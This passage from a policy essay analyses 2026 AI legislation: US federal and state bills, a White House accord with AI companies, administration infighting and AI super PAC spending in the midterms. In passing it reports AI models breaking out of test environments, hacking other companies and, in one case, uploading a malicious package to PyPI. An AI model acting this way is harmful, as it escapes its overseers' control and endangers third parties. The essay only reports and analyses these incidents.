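The proposals also became stronger between June and December. A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In mid-September, Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws, and they also wanted a duty of care, which would oblige AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable"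 (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Campaigners had asked for that change. On 16 September the campaign group ARI (2026) and a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders about "plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and respect for state laws. They used alarming language to argue that Congress should hurry, and their requests were mostly technical. But the summer's incidents, Coxon's thread and the midterm elections all came between the June draft and the December bills, so nobody can say how much the letter or any other warning contributed.

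The White House also acted, but without accepting the warnings. On 29 September, 15 days after Donald Trump called the danger a hoax, six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance presented the accord as working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

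A "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, followed in October, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews due in January.

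On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that the new term covers AI in general. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence now have to explain that they don't mean ordinary chatbots.

### The split inside the White House

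Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) summarizes an article in The Atlantic about Trump's advisers. Bessent and Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, seemed open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* attributes the panic inside the administration to "apocalyptic warnings".

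The warnings may have widened the Trump administration's split over AI policy, but they can't have started it. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported on 2 September, six days before Coxon's thread, that the Commerce Department and the White House science office were competing for control of AI policy. The administration had finished but not published a framework for reviewing some models before release, and was still debating whether to create a new regulatory body. A White House spokesperson called the reported rift "fake news". *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

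Extinction may not have been their main worry, either. Another summary, Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), cites The New York Times on a private debate about whether AI could destabilize the economy. These reports are weak evidence of anyone's motives, because they are second-hand accounts of what insiders said, and insiders often have a reason to make a rival look reckless or hysterical.

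By November, Bessent and Lutnick were fighting over a different issue, Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's advanced chips, on which Bessent wanted a tougher policy (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). A person can want tighter control of AI chips out of fear of China without giving any thought to losing control of AI, so a story about doomers against accelerationists would miss this dispute.

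### Rules that put the burden on developers

The best-known attempt to write precaution into American law was California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess the models' risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, a much lower standard than proving that nothing could go wrong.

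Many opponents said the bill would drive AI companies out of California and discourage people from publishing models that others could modify. Some also disputed the fear behind it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that existential risk was an illusion promoted by a few think tanks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he didn't call its supporters alarmists. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and so could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones. Publicly, he accepted the precautionary argument but rejected this application of it. His critics suspected that lobbying mattered more, and a veto message is weak evidence of a governor's motives.

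New York's RAISE Act lost a similar provision. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amendments removing the ban.

The federal bills of late 2026 were again precautionary. Hashim and colleagues compare the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

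| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Before a release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |

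The MONITOR Act puts the heaviest burden on developers because its default is to prohibit release. If a new model's tests are inconclusive, the developer has to wait. Under a law that only lets the government block a release, a model with inconclusive tests would usually come out, unless an official was willing to act on doubtful evidence. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which is surprising for an administration that says it prefers not to regulate.

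Requiring approval before release wouldn't have prevented the summer's break-ins, which all happened during tests. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to preventing them, since evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would turn Dario Amodei's idea of pacing into a legal power. But most of the Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current rate of progress.

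*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) uses all three framings. Beyer cites a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use, a plain statement of the precautionary burden of proof. Jacobs points to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Each may have been talking to different voters, so we can't tell from the press release which argument persuaded the sponsors themselves.

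By contrast, Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might have made blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. The draft was evidently much less cautious than the essay in which Amodei had warned, a month earlier, that AI was advancing too fast.

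None of the federal bills had become law by 4 December 2026. All of them will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### Engineering steps written into law

The rules that governments have adopted look more like hazard analysis. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies voluntarily show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter must identify serious risks, including loss of control, estimate how large they are, and compare them with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" it wrote beforehand. It must also leave a safety margin and explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This is close to a safety case, except that the company chooses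 its own criteria. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The American state laws call for less analysis but are mandatory. The table relies partly on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Main duties for the largest developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
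| EU code of practice | Assess listed risks, set acceptance criteria, report to the AI Office | Voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
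| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One of the causes it lists is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which is the alarmists' central fear. The bill attracted much less opposition than SB 1047 had.

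Precise definitions can also leave out the incidents people most wanted to know about. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The company disclosed the incident, but SB 53 may not have required it to. The June federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out deception.

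People who argued for hazard analysis deserve only part of the credit for the engineering steps in these laws. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and other companies promised theirs in Seoul, so legislators were largely making an existing practice compulsory. That helps explain why Anthropic could endorse SB 53. It also limits what the laws achieve, because a company can publish a framework without searching systematically for hazards. Mylius found that the leading companies had published theirs without such a search.

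Technical wording also reassures people who dislike regulation and lets them support a bill without believing in a machine takeover. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed further duties on developers with large AI budgets. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte praised the bill because those limits would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape".

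### The label in lobbying and the midterms

Opponents of regulation have used "doomer" to make strict rules look like a product of panic. When Biden signed his executive order on AI in 2023, TheWrap quoted Andrew Ng calling licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that came from worries about destruction. The start-up investor Garry Tan told TheWrap that "AI doomers" might be unintentionally helping big companies by "pushing for heavy regulation based on fear". A politician who hears these arguments can see opposing licences as a calm response that protects small businesses.

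By 2026 both sides had a lot of money to spend on elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) counts $125 million in donations to it from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, and from Marc Andreessen's investment firm and its founders. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company ruled out spending its money on elections.

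Voters would often not have guessed that the advertisements had anything to do with AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both, and neither mentions AI. Groups linked to Public First also supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump, in advertisements that do not mention AI either.

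The advertisements Koltai describes suggest that Leading the Future did not think "doomer" was an effective insult among ordinary voters, and that Public First did not think fear of extinction won votes. Both organizations could afford to find out what works, and had good reason to use these messages if they did. The "doomer" label seems to be aimed mainly at politicians, investors and journalists, who already follow the argument.

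*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, more than a quarter of it on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

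In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

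Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That claim is hard to reconcile with New York, where Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and its candidate still lost. Leading the Future could claim New York as a victory, but it had spent $8.1 million on a race in which one supporter of AI safety beat another.

In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) interprets the result as a failure of industry money in general. She writes that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won the races their candidates were always going to win, but in competitive races they spent most of their money on losing candidates. Sam Altman seems to agree, at least about AI, since he said in October that the industry's money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated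 how much people dislike data centres and AI systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

I think we can learn very little from the result about extinction or the doomer label. The Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans backed by AI money may have lost simply because they were Republicans. Most of the spending went on primaries and safe seats. The ballot measures are much better evidence of a backlash, but people can vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills.

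### Whether technical wording lasts longer than alarm

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but the second required frameworks and incident reports and dropped the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Technical details have outlived the policies that introduced them. Biden's executive order used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for reporting on new models. Trump revoked the order, but California later adopted the same number, as did the FRONTIER Act. Britain's institute kept testing models after the word "safety" was removed from its name, and a president who had just called the danger a hoax signed an accord that included audits and internal controls.

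The revoked order is also the best counterexample, because its many technical requirements didn't stop an opponent from revoking it on the first day in office. Many state laws came close to being suspended for three years under the June draft, however sober their wording. SB 53 may have survived less because of its vocabulary than because statutes are harder to repeal than executive orders.

The comparison between SB 1047 and SB 53 is also less clear than it looks. Both bills addressed catastrophic risk, so Wiener kept the alarming idea and removed the parts that could have cost companies most. Mild rules tend to be written in technical language, but they may last because powerful people have little reason to attack them. If so, a ban on releasing dangerous models would remain controversial even if it were written in technical language.

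Alarm fades faster than technical wording, but it can widen the range of rules that politicians will consider. Legislators dropped release bans in California and New York when the public was paying little attention. Approval before release became a serious federal proposal only after the incidents and warnings of 2026. The accord's audits are voluntary, so they will show what happens when attention moves on. If companies hire auditors by 31 December and quietly let them go a year later, the technical wording will have lasted but had little effect.
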